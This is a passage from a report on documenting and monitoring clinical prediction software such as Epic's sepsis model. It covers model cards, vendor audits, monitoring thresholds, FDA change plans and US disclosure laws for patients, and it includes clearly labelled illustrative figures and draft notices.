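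One can also test explanations by planting faulty ones. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the explanations for insulin doses in 10 cases, without telling the clinicians, and compared their effect with that of the real ones. If clinicians find the shuffled explanations as persuasive as the real ones, the explanations are only making the advice look more convincing.

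These tests need more people than most hospitals would guess. Suppose clinicians who are right at first keep their answer half the time when the output is wrong, and the hospital hopes the notice will raise this to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, it needs about 170 such decisions in each group. If each nurse sees four planted errors and gets two of those cases right at first, each group needs somewhat more than 85 nurses, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. A small hospital can still run the comprehension test, which identifies the worst notices with very few people, and share the other tests with other users of the same software.

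The hospital then has to weight the two rates by how often each situation arises. Suppose a notice had helped the dermatologists keep 10 percentage points more of their right answers when the advice was wrong, but made them correct 5 points fewer of their wrong answers when it was right. The notice would have done slight harm overall, saving about 57 answers and losing about 69, because the second situation was more common.

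The notice should be tested with as many alerts as staff will really get, because they may read it carefully on the fifth alert and overlook it on the fiftieth. Kim and colleagues cite a review in which doctors overrode more than 90% of alerts, often, it seems, because they had too much else to do. The number of alerts depends on the threshold. With 100 admissions a day, Duke's mortality model would produce about 12 alerts a day at a threshold of 0.04, of which 1.5 would be true, and about 5 at 0.10, of which 1.1 would be true.

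### What written cases leave out

All of this evidence comes from studies of people reading cases at a desk. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that such studies can mislead. Clinicians rarely accept or reject advice outright, and may follow part of it or get a new idea from it. They may also see the advice at a different point than in the study, such as after they have placed the order. The system usually handles only a small part of their work, and they may find it useful for something the study didn't measure, such as explaining a decision to a colleague.

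Their most telling example is that a study will record that wrong diagnostic advice "misled" a doctor, when on a ward the same doctor might have ordered a test that revealed the mistake. The strep experiment shows that the objection can also apply to studies that find a benefit. If Gomez and colleagues had asked only for a diagnosis, they would have found a clear success and missed the extra tests, which they noticed because they also asked what the clinician would do next.

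Written cases may exaggerate the harm from wrong advice, because a real doctor can examine the patient again. They may also understate it, because a participant at a desk is not tired and has no other patients waiting. Nobody can tell in advance which error is larger for a given system. Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep measuring reliance, but in more realistic work, and to follow the effects on what clinicians do next.

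A hospital can do this by introducing the notice ward by ward, in random order. For the sepsis notice, it should compare how soon nurses examine patients after an alert, how often they check a patient whose blood count is late, and how many patients without sepsis receive antibiotics. It should also look at patients with sepsis for whom no alert fired, since these are the patients a reassuring screen could harm. The comparison should run for several months, because staff may read a new notice closely in the first week but hardly at all by the tenth.

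## Giving engineers and hospital reviewers the full record

A ward notice can be short because the master record holds the details. When a nurse reports that sepsis alerts have stopped, an engineer has to work out whether the software has failed, a laboratory feed has changed or a colleague has raised the threshold. The hospital's review committee has to decide whether the system should be running. Both work from the master record, so it has to make sense to someone who has never met the people who set the system up.

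### What the record should contain

The example entries below are for a sepsis alert at an imaginary hospital.

| Item | Example entry | Why somebody will need it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model 2, trained on local patients in March, live since 1 April | Two models with the same name can behave differently |
| Inputs and units | Creatinine in mg/dL, latest result from the past 24 hours, main laboratory | The same blood sample reads 1.0 in mg/dL and 88 in µmol/L |
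| Threshold | 14 (20 until 2 May); the informatics lead may change it once the committee agrees | An investigator has to know which value applied on the day |
| Muting rule | No repeat alert for the same patient within 8 hours | On the ward, a muted alert looks the same as no alert |
| Validation | Sensitivity, positive predictive value and number of cases for each site, ward type and patient group | A good average can hide a ward where the alert is useless |
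| Known failures | No valid score in the first hour without a blood count | Engineers can hide such scores, and reviewers can count the patients affected |
| Logs | Every input, score, alert and click, with the time, version and threshold | Nobody can reconstruct these after an incident |
| Rollback plan | Who can switch the alert off at 3 a.m., what to restore, and what staff do meanwhile | A fault at night can't wait for a meeting |

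Rolling back a model safely means restoring its settings too. The first Epic sepsis model ran at Michigan with a threshold of 6, while the second needed a threshold of 14 to reach 60% sensitivity there. If an engineer restored the first model but left the threshold at 14, many of its alerts would be silenced, and staff might assume fewer patients had sepsis. The record should therefore store the version, threshold and muting rule as a single set, and someone should practise restoring it.

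The committee needs the test results, the open faults and a statement, written before launch, of the results that would make it withdraw the system. Without that statement, a committee that has just paid for an alert will be tempted to explain away bad figures. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* lists eight questions that potential users in a European research network wanted vendors to answer, including what the tool adds to the best existing method and how people might misuse it. These are good questions to ask before a purchase, but none covers who can change the settings afterwards or who would notice a fault.

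### Two current formats, field by field

In *SMART*, Lohachab, Jung and colleagues (2026) propose a card with seven sections and a controlled history of changes. Their example is a model that estimates whether a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, will have a moderate or severe flare-up within 12 months. The example's values are illustrative.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) wrote its *applied model card* for developers to fill in and for hospitals to read when they buy or oversee a system. The comparison uses the draft in CHAI (2024). The coalition still calls the card a draft on its website (CHAI, *Applied Model Card*), but now offers it as an interactive form, with a public registry of completed cards.

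| What the reader looks for | SMART card, COPD example | CHAI card |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Coded as "decision_support", with a description in words | Free text on use, workflow and human oversight |
| Eligible patients | Coded: aged 40 or over, confirmed COPD, at least 12 months of records | Free text |
| Exclusions | Diagnosing COPD, telling it from asthma, grading its severity; children | Free text on settings and uses to avoid |
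| Training data | 12,438 records from one network, 2018 to 2023 | Free text, including who the data represent |
| Inputs | 12 inputs, 5 numeric and 7 categorical | Source and type of data, and whether race, sex, age and similar facts are inputs |
| Performance | Separate fields for claimed results (AUROC 0.78) and validated results (pending) | Results for usefulness, fairness and safety, each with the type of test |
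| Monitoring | Quarterly; validate again if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or prevalence shifts by more than 10% | Free text on how and how often the developer checks and updates the system |
| History | Linked versions, with a log of who wrote, reviewed and published each card | Version and release date |
| Threshold, who may change it, muting, rollback | No such field described | No such field |

The last row matters most to an engineer. A hospital can use either card as the vendor's part of the record, but it has to write the items in that row itself.

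SMART's best feature is that it separates the developer's claims from what somebody has validated. In the COPD example, a reviewer can see at once that nobody has confirmed the AUROC of 0.78. On the CHAI card, developers are instead supposed to report whether each test was internal, external, local or prospective, which is also useful if they do.

The completed CHAI example shows that a filled-in card can still leave out a lot. It describes Aidoc software that flags head scans with suspected bleeding, and reports 96% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 220 scans. Those percentages are consistent with the software flagging 100 of 104 scans with bleeding and correctly not flagging 110 of 116 without, which would mean that nearly half of the test scans showed bleeding. The positive predictive value would be 94% in that sample, but about 67% if only 1 scan in 10 showed bleeding. The card lists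 positive predictive value among the measures tested but gives no figure for it. It also lists known biases as "None", although it notes that the racial make-up of the test sample was unavailable.

SMART also controls how a card changes. One person writes the card, another reviews it and a third publishes it. The software records each step on a blockchain, a shared log that no single organisation can rewrite. The log includes a digital fingerprint of the card, so if a hospital and a vendor are in dispute after an injury, they can check whether anyone has altered the text. The fingerprint can't show that the text was true, and Lohachab and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently confirms the entries for validated results.

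The design makes rollback awkward because the old card has to be withdrawn before anyone can create the card for a new version, and nobody can reactivate a withdrawn card. An engineer who restores the old model would therefore need a new card for it, which a reviewer would have to approve in the middle of an emergency.

### What a machine-readable field allows

Suppose the laboratory plans to report creatinine in a different unit. If every card lists the model's inputs in coded fields, an engineer can search for all the models that use creatinine and fix them before the change. With free-text cards, somebody has to read them all and may miss the one that lists only "kidney function".

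Coded fields also let software act on limits that free text can only describe to a doctor. The COPD card defines its patients in OMOP, a shared format and vocabulary for health records in which the disease has the number 255573. A hospital whose records use OMOP can count how many of its own patients fit the definition before it buys the model. Once the model is running, software could enforce the card's age limit by withholding the score for a patient of 35. It could also compare two versions of the card line by line and block publication of a card with an empty field.

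But a code that software accepts can still be useless to people. The COPD example gives "decision_support" as both the clinical function and the intended purpose, and a reviewer would learn very little from that without the description beside it. The example's fields for validated results contain placeholder numbers marked as pending. A program that copied the numbers without the mark would present invented figures as test results. The trigger for a new validation is also ambiguous. If 20% of patients have flare-ups, a shift of "more than 10%" could mean a rise above 22% or above 30%, and someone has to choose which before software can apply the trigger.

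Reasons are also hard to express in coded fields. Duke's warning against using its mortality score to ration intensive care beds works because a doctor can follow the argument. A good record will use coded fields for information that software should check and full sentences for anything people have to understand.

Cards can't yet move easily between different companies' software. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, has a draft specification called *AI Transparency on FHIR*. One of its examples links to Aidoc's card as a structured file.

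### What the documents for 12 Epic models left out

The most thorough check of a vendor's documentation is now several years old. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) combined 15 reporting guidelines into a list of 220 different items to report. In March 2021 the team obtained Epic's documentation, called model briefs, for 12 of its most widely adopted models. Four reviewers checked each brief against the list, and a fifth settled disagreements.

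The median brief gave 39% of the items that applied to it (range 31% to 47%). All 12 briefs described the model's inputs and explained how clinicians should use it. The missing items mostly concerned reliability and running the system, as these figures from the paper and from *Supplementary Online Content* (Lu, Callahan and Patel, 2022) show.

| Item | Share of briefs that gave it |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 100% |
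| Positive predictive value | 67% |
| Version of the model | 45% |
| Sensitivity | 42% |
| How to update the model or tune it locally | 42% |
| A test on outside data | 33% |
| Results by patient group | 33% |
| Specificity | 8% |
| Amount of missing data | 8% |
| When to stop using the model | 8% |
| Confidence intervals or similar | 0% |
| Calibration plot | 0% |
| Checks on incoming data | 0% |
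| Whether staff can quickly restore an earlier version | 0% |

Reviewers scored generously, giving credit when in doubt and in one case accepting advice to contact a support representative as a description of how to test a model in a new setting. However, no brief should contain all 220 items, and Lu and colleagues warn against reading too much into the overall percentage because the items are not equally important. Adding several near-duplicate accuracy measures could raise a brief's score even if it still lacked the instructions an engineer needs to undo an update.

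Documentation doesn't help if nobody acts on it. The brief for the first sepsis model listed medication orders among the inputs, so a careful reader could have realized that the score might reflect what doctors already suspected. Hospitals still adopted the model widely.

After the team shared an early version of the paper, Epic updated its briefs to include confidence intervals, its method of filling in missing data and more detail on the algorithms. The 39% therefore describes the 2021 documents, not the ones a hospital would receive today.

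No published study seems to have repeated the audit on Epic's current briefs. The nearest equivalent is *Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements*, which examined what 35 developers of record software published under the US certification rules. All 35 were certified, although their reporting was inconsistent and often incomplete. The study covers more companies than the Epic audit, but it examined public risk management reports, not the briefs, so it can't show whether the briefs have improved.

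### How many hospitals test for themselves

A hospital can fill many of these gaps by testing the model on its own patients. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2023 survey responses from 2,425 non-federal US hospitals, as reported in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. They found that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models in their record software. Of those, 61% had tested the models locally for accuracy and 44% for bias. Testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models.

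Testing has since become more common. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the share of hospitals testing models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share testing for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% of hospitals also monitored models after launch.

Hospitals reported these figures themselves. The survey asked what proportion of their models they had evaluated with local data, and analysts usually count a hospital as testing its models if it answered "most" or "all", according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. A hospital that tested nine minor models but not its sepsis alert would meet that standard. The figures also can't show how thorough the tests were, or whether any hospital switched off a model because of a bad result.

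Cost explains part of the gap, so free software may narrow it. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems* describes a program that tests AI products on a hospital's own patient data and breaks down the results by age, sex and race or ethnicity. Someone at the hospital still has to interpret those results. Epic's own products are among those the program checks, but the code is open, so outsiders can inspect how it calculates the results.

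### How a correct record becomes wrong

A record that is accurate at approval can be misleading a year later, even if nobody edits it. One cause is drift. For example, a hospital may open a cancer unit, or doctors may start ordering a blood test for different reasons, which changes what a given result means.

Software updates can also change a system's error rates. Epic recommends training the second sepsis model on at least 35,000 local visits, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. A hospital with 15,000 visits a year would need more than two years of data to reach that number, and some of the data may be out of date. Each time the model is trained this way, the resulting version has its own error rates.

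Local changes are the easiest to overlook, because the vendor doesn't know about them and the hospital may not think of them as changes to the software. The same review reports that Epic's End-of-Life Index, at a threshold of 45, had 23% sensitivity and 98% specificity among people aged 65 or over in the south-eastern US, but 63% sensitivity and 70% specificity among patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford. A hospital that extended the index from its general clinics to a cancer clinic could see a shift of that size even if nobody changed the model or the threshold.

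Figures can also differ because people counted differently. The positive predictive values of 12% and 8% for the first sepsis model at a threshold of 6 both come from Michigan, from studies that covered different periods and may have counted different scores. The review nevertheless cites them as evidence that the same threshold performs differently at different sites. The record should state the counting rule beside each figure so that readers don't mistake a difference between analysts' methods for drift in the model's performance.

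### A monitoring example

Suppose a hospital expects its sepsis alert to perform as the second Epic model did at Michigan, with 188 alerts per 1,000 visits, a positive predictive value of 13% and a sensitivity of 60%. It reviews the system if the number of alerts differs from the expected number by more than 15%, or if the positive predictive value falls below 10% or sensitivity below 50%. The monthly figures are invented.

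| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with a usable score | 4,000 | 3,800 | 4,100 | 4,000 |
| Expected alerts | 752 | 714 | 771 | 752 |
| Observed alerts | 770 | 700 | 905 | 520 |
| Difference | +2% | −2% | +17% | −31% |
| True alerts | 102 | 94 | 101 | 78 |
| Positive predictive value | 13.2% | 13.4% | 11.2% | 15.0% |
| Missed sepsis cases | 66 | 63 | 66 | 86 |
| Sensitivity | 61% | 60% | 60% | 48% |

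In March the number of alerts triggers a review. The engineer finds that a manager has switched the alert on in a surgical recovery ward, where a fast heart rate is common and usually harmless. The committee switches the alert off in that ward until somebody has tested it there.

The problem in April is more dangerous. The laboratory has renamed a test result, so the model no longer receives it and raises fewer alerts. The alert has caught about 20 fewer patients with sepsis than it would have at its usual sensitivity. A committee that followed only the positive predictive value would be pleased, because that figure is the best of the year.

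The number of alerts is a crude measure, but it is available every day, while the other two figures can't be calculated until staff establish who had sepsis. After five days in April the hospital would have about 87 alerts instead of the expected 125, a gap far too large to be chance. The engineer should tell the informatics lead that day. The lead should warn ward managers that the absence of an alert is even less reassuring than usual, and tell the committee chair, who can suspend the alert. The lead should also ask the vendor whether other customers have the same fault.

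The limits have to suit the size of the hospital. With about 750 alerts a month, the positive predictive value would vary by chance between about 11% and 16% in 19 months out of 20. A hospital with a tenth of the visits would have about 75 alerts a month, and the range would widen to about 6% to 21%. Its value would fall below the 10% limit in about one month in five even with nothing wrong, and staff would soon ignore the warning. That hospital should calculate the value over several months and rely more on checks that the system is receiving its inputs.

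Outcomes can also arrive too late to be much use. The COPD card specifies a quarterly review, but the model predicts flare-ups over the next 12 months. A review in April 2026 could fully assess only predictions made by April 2025. For later predictions, reviewers would have to rely on checks of the inputs and the average score.

A successful system can also appear to get worse. If doctors act on a high mortality score and the patient survives, the score counts as a false alarm in the monthly figures. Before replacing a model whose positive predictive value has fallen, the committee should check whether care of the flagged patients has improved.

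### Changes that the manufacturer plans in advance

In the US, a manufacturer usually needs FDA to review a significant change to an authorised device before making it. Aidoc's card describes this route, in which the company retrains its algorithm and submits the new version to FDA. A manufacturer can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what benefits and risks it expects. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* lists these plans, version control and scheduled retraining as responses to drift.

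Such a plan could let a vendor repair a drifting sepsis model in weeks. But the vendor will check the new version against its own test data, which may include no patients from the hospital that receives it. Sensitivity could rise overall but fall on one hospital's cancer ward. The hospital should ask whether a device has a plan, read which changes it allows, and run each new version silently before relying on it. The plan covers only the manufacturer's changes, so it won't record that a hospital has moved its threshold from 14 to 20.

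A hospital could apply the same idea to its own settings. The committee might let the informatics lead move the threshold between 12 and 18, provided the expected sensitivity stays above 55% and the record includes the new figures before the change. Any threshold outside that range would go back to the committee.

### Secrecy, gaming and the burden of documentation

Vendors have a legitimate interest in secrecy, since a competitor could copy a model from its full formula. Only one of the 12 briefs gave the weights of its inputs, which Lu and colleagues found unsurprising. US certification rules allowed for this interest even when they required the source attributes. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach*, a developer could comply without sharing its model with an outside organisation.

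An engineer can run and repair a sepsis alert without the formula, using the list of inputs, their units, the version and the known faults. A committee can judge the alert from results on local patients. Secrecy about where the evidence came from is harder to justify than secrecy about the formula. Aidoc treats the names of the institutions that supplied its data and the exact size of its training sets as proprietary, and leaves them off its card. A hospital would want to know if it had supplied some of the data, because a test on its own patients might then be less independent than it looked. Since the vendor's worry is about competitors, it could share these details with hospitals under a confidentiality agreement.

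Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from checking reviewers' work. Lu and colleagues could not publish the passages behind their scores because of Epic's copyright policy, and the briefs are available only through an institutional login.

A vendor can also game the model card by filling in every field truthfully but misleadingly. It can pick the definition of sepsis that gives the highest AUROC, or test on a sample in which half the patients are ill. A registry offers little protection against this. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards* explains that a listing shows that the vendor completed the card correctly, not that the model works for a particular hospital's patients. The best defence is to have someone other than the vendor enter the local results.

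Hospitals can game their own figures too. A manager under pressure to improve the positive predictive value can raise the threshold, but the system will then miss more patients. This is another reason to track sensitivity as well, and to log every threshold change.

The complaint about burden is partly right, because no vendor should have to complete 220 items and no committee would read them. But writing a card need not take long. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source* reports that Aidoc completed its card in about three to four hours because it could reuse documents it had prepared for the FDA. Digital Health Insights reports a much larger official estimate, that the proposed US rollback would save developers 1.4 million hours in its first year. That estimate covers more than half of all the certification criteria, so it is of little use for judging how long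 model cards take.

Producing the evidence takes the most time. Stanford's audit of two models took 115 hours of staff time, and a hospital or vendor that hasn't done such work can't fill in the card honestly, however long it spends on it. The work is necessary for safety whether or not a form requires the results. A small company with no FDA file to copy from will find this harder than Aidoc did, which is a good reason to let it write "not tested" without penalty. Otherwise it will be tempted to write something vague.

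### What a hospital can require by contract

CHAI recommends that developers issue a new card, tied to the software version, whenever they change the intended use or the structure of the model, discover a new risk, or see a significant change in the main results. It also advises hospitals to ask for an updated card every year. These recommendations bind nobody unless the parties write them into a contract. Besides the attributes that certification used to require, a hospital could ask for:

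- written notice, perhaps 30 days ahead, of any change to the model or its inputs, with test results and a new card
- access to the old version until the hospital has tested the new one
- a definition and unit for every input
- prompt warning of faults that other customers find
- permission to test the system silently and to publish the results
- logs in a format that other software can read, including after the contract ends
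- the right to switch the system off at any time without a financial penalty, and the vendor's help with any investigation

Vendors will resist some of these clauses, partly because keeping an old version running costs money. They may also have to fix a security flaw the same day, so the clause on notice needs an exception for urgent repairs. The vendor should still tell the hospital about an urgent repair when it happens, and the hospital should test the system afterwards.

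A hospital that can get only a few of these terms should prioritize notice of changes and access to logs. It can use them to find many of the other problems itself, and may not know which model it is running without them. Permission to publish helps small hospitals elsewhere the most, because they could then read a larger hospital's results for the same version.

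## Informing patients and the public

A hospital whose contract lets it publish its test results still has to decide what to publish and for whom. A patient whose care a system affects needs to know that staff used it, what it influenced and how to reach a person about it. The public needs to know which systems are in use, how well they work and who is accountable for them. These needs call for different documents, because a patient waiting for a blood test has no use for results by age group, and a journalist comparing hospitals learns little from a leaflet with a phone number.

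### What anyone can look up

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The list had 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Each entry identifies the product, the company and the submission number. The FDA also posts documents such as summaries of safety and effectiveness, but Carey points out in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that these omit most of what the company submitted.

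FDA describes the list as not exhaustive. Lenz (2025), in *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, notes that FDA did not update it between September 2024 and July 2025. The list also covers only products that FDA regulates, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes as a subset of the AI used in health care. The Regulatory Review observes that models hospitals build for themselves and assistants based on language models are often outside it. Because the list covers products, a patient can't use it to find out whether a particular hospital runs a sepsis alert.

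A reader could also mistake a device's presence on the list for proof that it helps patients. Most devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing product. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 3 of 1,357 devices had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

EUDAMED, the European database of medical devices, has no public summary of safety and performance for most AI devices, because EU law requires one only for implantable devices and those in the highest risk class. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* reports that, as of 2023, an entry showed whether a device was software but not whether it used AI.

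The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is closer to what the public needs. A public body fills in a record for each algorithmic tool, with a short plain summary followed by technical detail, and the government publishes the records online. Each record covers who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into a decision, how people oversee it and what risks it carries. But the requirement to complete these records is aimed at central government, so they are not a guide to the software that local hospitals use.

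### How much the public documents contain

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the public could find out about 14 radiology products on sale in Europe, all in class IIb, the second highest risk class. In January 2023 the researchers searched EUDAMED, the vendors' websites (for up to ten minutes each) and open-access papers with at least one author from the vendor. They answered 55 questions about each product, giving 1 point for full information, half a point for partial information and 0 for none.

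Product scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The four products without a scientific paper all scored below 12%. The table shows, for some of the questions, how many products had at least partial information.

| Question | Products, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| What data go in and what comes out | 14 |
| Performance results | 10 |
| Comparison with human experts | 8 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
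| Results for different demographic groups | 5 |
| Demographic groups for which users should be cautious | 4 |
| Possible harm from wrong outputs | 1 |
| How the vendor monitors for bias | 0 |

Some vendors did publish useful information about their products' limits. The maker of Transpara, which helps detect breast cancer, disclosed that its training data over-represented Western populations and that this might explain weaker results in an Asian setting. By contrast, only four of the 14 products were in EUDAMED (listing was not yet compulsory), and only one of those entries had anything in the field for critical warnings. It said the product should not be used alone for diagnosis, which would not help a patient judge whether it works for people like her.

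The score has obvious weaknesses. One person did the scoring, every question counted equally, and a false statement would have earned as many points as a true one. Fehr and colleagues also excluded papers without a vendor author, so the score measures the vendor's openness and leaves out independent tests, which a sceptical reader would want most. The ten-minute limit seems fair, though, since few patients would search longer.

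The American documents have similar gaps. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) examined the FDA's list and the attached summaries for all 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC were typically unavailable, according to an account by RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices, on average 1.2 years after authorisation. Most such recalls would not appear in a public entry that nobody updates after launch.

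Publishing more of the same documents would help researchers more than patients. *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices*, by Shick, Webber and colleagues at the FDA (2024), includes patients and caregivers among the people who use information from these devices to make decisions. But AuntMinnie's *FDA defines 'transparency' for AI medical devices* reports, citing the same article, that few products come with an explanation of the algorithm that consumers can understand.

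### What the law requires hospitals to tell patients

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires disclosure of AI use in messages to patients, but not in decisions about them. When a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their health, the message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a person. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter, on screen throughout an online chat, and at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed.

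This law doesn't cover the sepsis alert because the alert sends nothing to the patient. It also doesn't cover a language-model assistant that drafts a reply about test results, once a doctor has reviewed the draft. That exemption is reasonable if the doctor reads the draft carefully, since the doctor is then responsible for it. But the patient can't tell whether the doctor read it carefully or just clicked to approve it.

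Texas goes further, with two laws that apply to care itself. Senate Bill 1188 requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, including for recommendations based on a patient's record. It does not specify what the notice must contain or whether it must be in writing, according to the National Law Review. The second law, *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), is a chapter of the state's business code that took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a provider who uses AI in a service or treatment to tell the patient by the day that care begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, but it can be a link to a web page.

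The chapter requires a notice that the consumer "is interacting with" an AI system. This wording suits a chatbot but is confusing for a sepsis alert, which can read a patient's record while the patient is asleep. In *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory thinks the duty could reach virtually any AI system used in care, so a Texas hospital should probably give notice of the alert anyway and add a sentence about what it does.

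Neither Texas law requires the hospital to tell a patient how well the system works. Under the newer law, the state's attorney general may demand performance measures and known limitations, but only after receiving a complaint. Patients can't sue under that law, and a provider that fixes a violation within 60 days of the attorney general's notice avoids a penalty. A patient who has learned only that the hospital uses AI would have little basis for a complaint about its accuracy.

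California considered requiring much more. Under the March 2026 version of the bill described in the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575* (2026), hospitals would have had to disclose each tool's intended use, inputs, known risks and limitations, validation and performance. They would have had to give this information in plain language to every patient whose care the tool had affected or whose information it had used, with a link in the patient's record.

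The proposal's breadth was a problem. A sepsis model that scores every adult in the hospital uses every adult's information, and the bill's definition also covered rules based on clinical guidelines. A patient on six medicines could have received a separate disclosure for each tool that checked them. According to the California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), opponents, including technology companies, argued that plain-language accounts of complex validation would burden staff without improving patients' understanding. The University of California estimated that a later version would cost it about $30 million a year, mostly for auditing systems and extracting data from vendors. That is largely the cost of gathering facts about the systems, and a hospital that keeps a good master record would already have paid much of it.

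Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026 over a section on retaliation against staff, not over the patient notices. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected to the section because it would have had the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards. He signed two other bills, one to preserve clinicians' independent judgement and one to make developers and users of AI deal with biased effects. Nonalgorithmic does not describe either as requiring hospitals to tell patients about a system's limits.

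### A notice for patients

A hospital can go beyond these laws in very few words. This draft is for the sepsis alert:

> **We use software to help spot sepsis**
>
> Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to an infection. While you are here, a computer program checks your record and alerts staff if you might have it. Most alerts are false alarms, and the program also misses many people who do have sepsis. A nurse or doctor always decides what to do. If you suddenly feel worse, tell a nurse at once instead of waiting for the program to alert staff. To ask whether the program affected your care, or to have a person look at a decision again, call [name and number].

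The draft leaves out the threshold, the version and the first-hour rule because patients can't act on them. It also leaves out the figure that about 1 in 8 alerts is right. Nurses need that figure to understand the alerts they get every day, but a frightened patient might take it as a reason to refuse a blood test. The statement "Most alerts are false alarms" is true and should still reassure someone who learns that an alert has fired.

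The advice to speak up is new and is probably the most useful sentence in the notice. Patients and families often notice a change before it appears in the record, and they could reasonably assume that they do not need to mention it because a computer is monitoring for sepsis.

Staff have to tell the patient in conversation what the system influenced, because a notice at admission comes too early to cover it. After an alert, a doctor could explain that the system flagged a possible infection, that she has examined the patient and thinks sepsis unlikely, and that she is ordering a blood test to be sure.

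### An entry for a public register

The entry below is for an imaginary hospital whose results match those of the second Epic model at Michigan. The hospital would fill in the brackets.

| Item | Public entry |
|---|---|
| System | Epic sepsis model, version 2 |
| Purpose | Warns staff that an adult patient may have sepsis; it does not order treatment |
| Where in use | [Wards and start date] |
| When it raises an alert | About 13 of every 100 patients flagged have sepsis |
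| When it doesn't | Of every 100 patients with sepsis, it flags about 42 and misses about 28; the other 30 meet the definition in their first hour, before it can give a reliable score |
| Patient groups | No clear differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity, but too few Asian and Hispanic patients to be sure |
| Not tested | Children; whether the alert saves lives |
| Evidence | 32,642 visits, November 2024 to March 2025; [who did the test and who paid for it; link to full results] |
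| Who answers for it | [Post responsible for the threshold and wards; vendor; contact for complaints] |
| Settings and changes | Threshold 14; [dated list of new versions, threshold changes, faults, suspensions and recalls] |

The register entry differs most from the ward notice in how it counts missed cases. The ward notice counts them only among patients the system can score, which suits a nurse who is looking at a score. The register counts them among all patients with sepsis, because a member of the public would assume that the figure covered everyone.

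The entry includes the threshold again because outsiders need it to compare hospitals and notice when one has changed its setting. It also names who did the test and who paid for it, which a researcher would want to know but a nurse doesn't need during a shift.

Hospitals will find the list of changes the hardest part to publish. If a renamed laboratory test stops the model from receiving its data and the alert misses 20 more patients than usual in a month, the communications office will want to leave the failure out. A register that lists only launches and upgrades is closer to advertising, so someone outside that office should control the entry.

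### Whether telling people does any good

Patients seem to want to know more. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, reports that patients find communication about AI in their care unclear. Patients in the European survey by Spagnolli and colleagues and in the Geneva workshops also said they wanted information about these systems, but we can't tell from this whether a notice would change anyone's trust or choices.

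The objection that notices become routine is strong. A hospital can comply with the Texas rule by adding a link to its admission paperwork, and a patient in pain will not open it. A notice also doesn't offer much of a choice if the hospital runs the alert on every adult and won't switch it off for one. More notices would only become more routine. A better approach is to give patients one short general notice at admission, and a specific explanation only when a system has changed what staff did.

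Detailed figures can also mislead patients. If Aidoc's software flags a patient's head scan, the patient may well read the 96% sensitivity on the software's card as a 96% chance of bleeding, when the real chance could be much lower. This risk is a reason to publish counts, such as how many of 100 flagged patients have the condition, and to test the wording, rather than to publish nothing and leave patients to guess.

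Neither objection is a strong argument against a public register, which can work even if only a few researchers, reporters and patient groups read it on everyone else's behalf. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why FDA Must Increase Transparency of Medical Devices Powered by Artificial Intelligence* describes an X-ray model that based its predictions partly on the type of machine that took the image, and suggests that developers might have corrected the flaw sooner if the model's logic had been more open. That is speculation, and a register entry like the one above would not have revealed the model's logic. But it would have let an outsider see that results were good at one hospital and poor at another with different machines, and ask why.

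A hospital can test its patient notice cheaply by randomly giving some patients the specific notice and others a vague one ("We use AI to support your care"), then asking both groups what they would do if they felt worse and no alert had fired. If 30% of patients with the vague notice would call a nurse straight away, and the hospital hopes the specific notice will raise this to 50%, it needs about 93 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also ask how far patients trust their doctors and count how many refuse tests after an alert. Refusals will probably be rare, so a trial this small could easily miss an increase, and the hospital would have to keep counting them after every ward has the notice.

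## Stating the limits of tools built on language models

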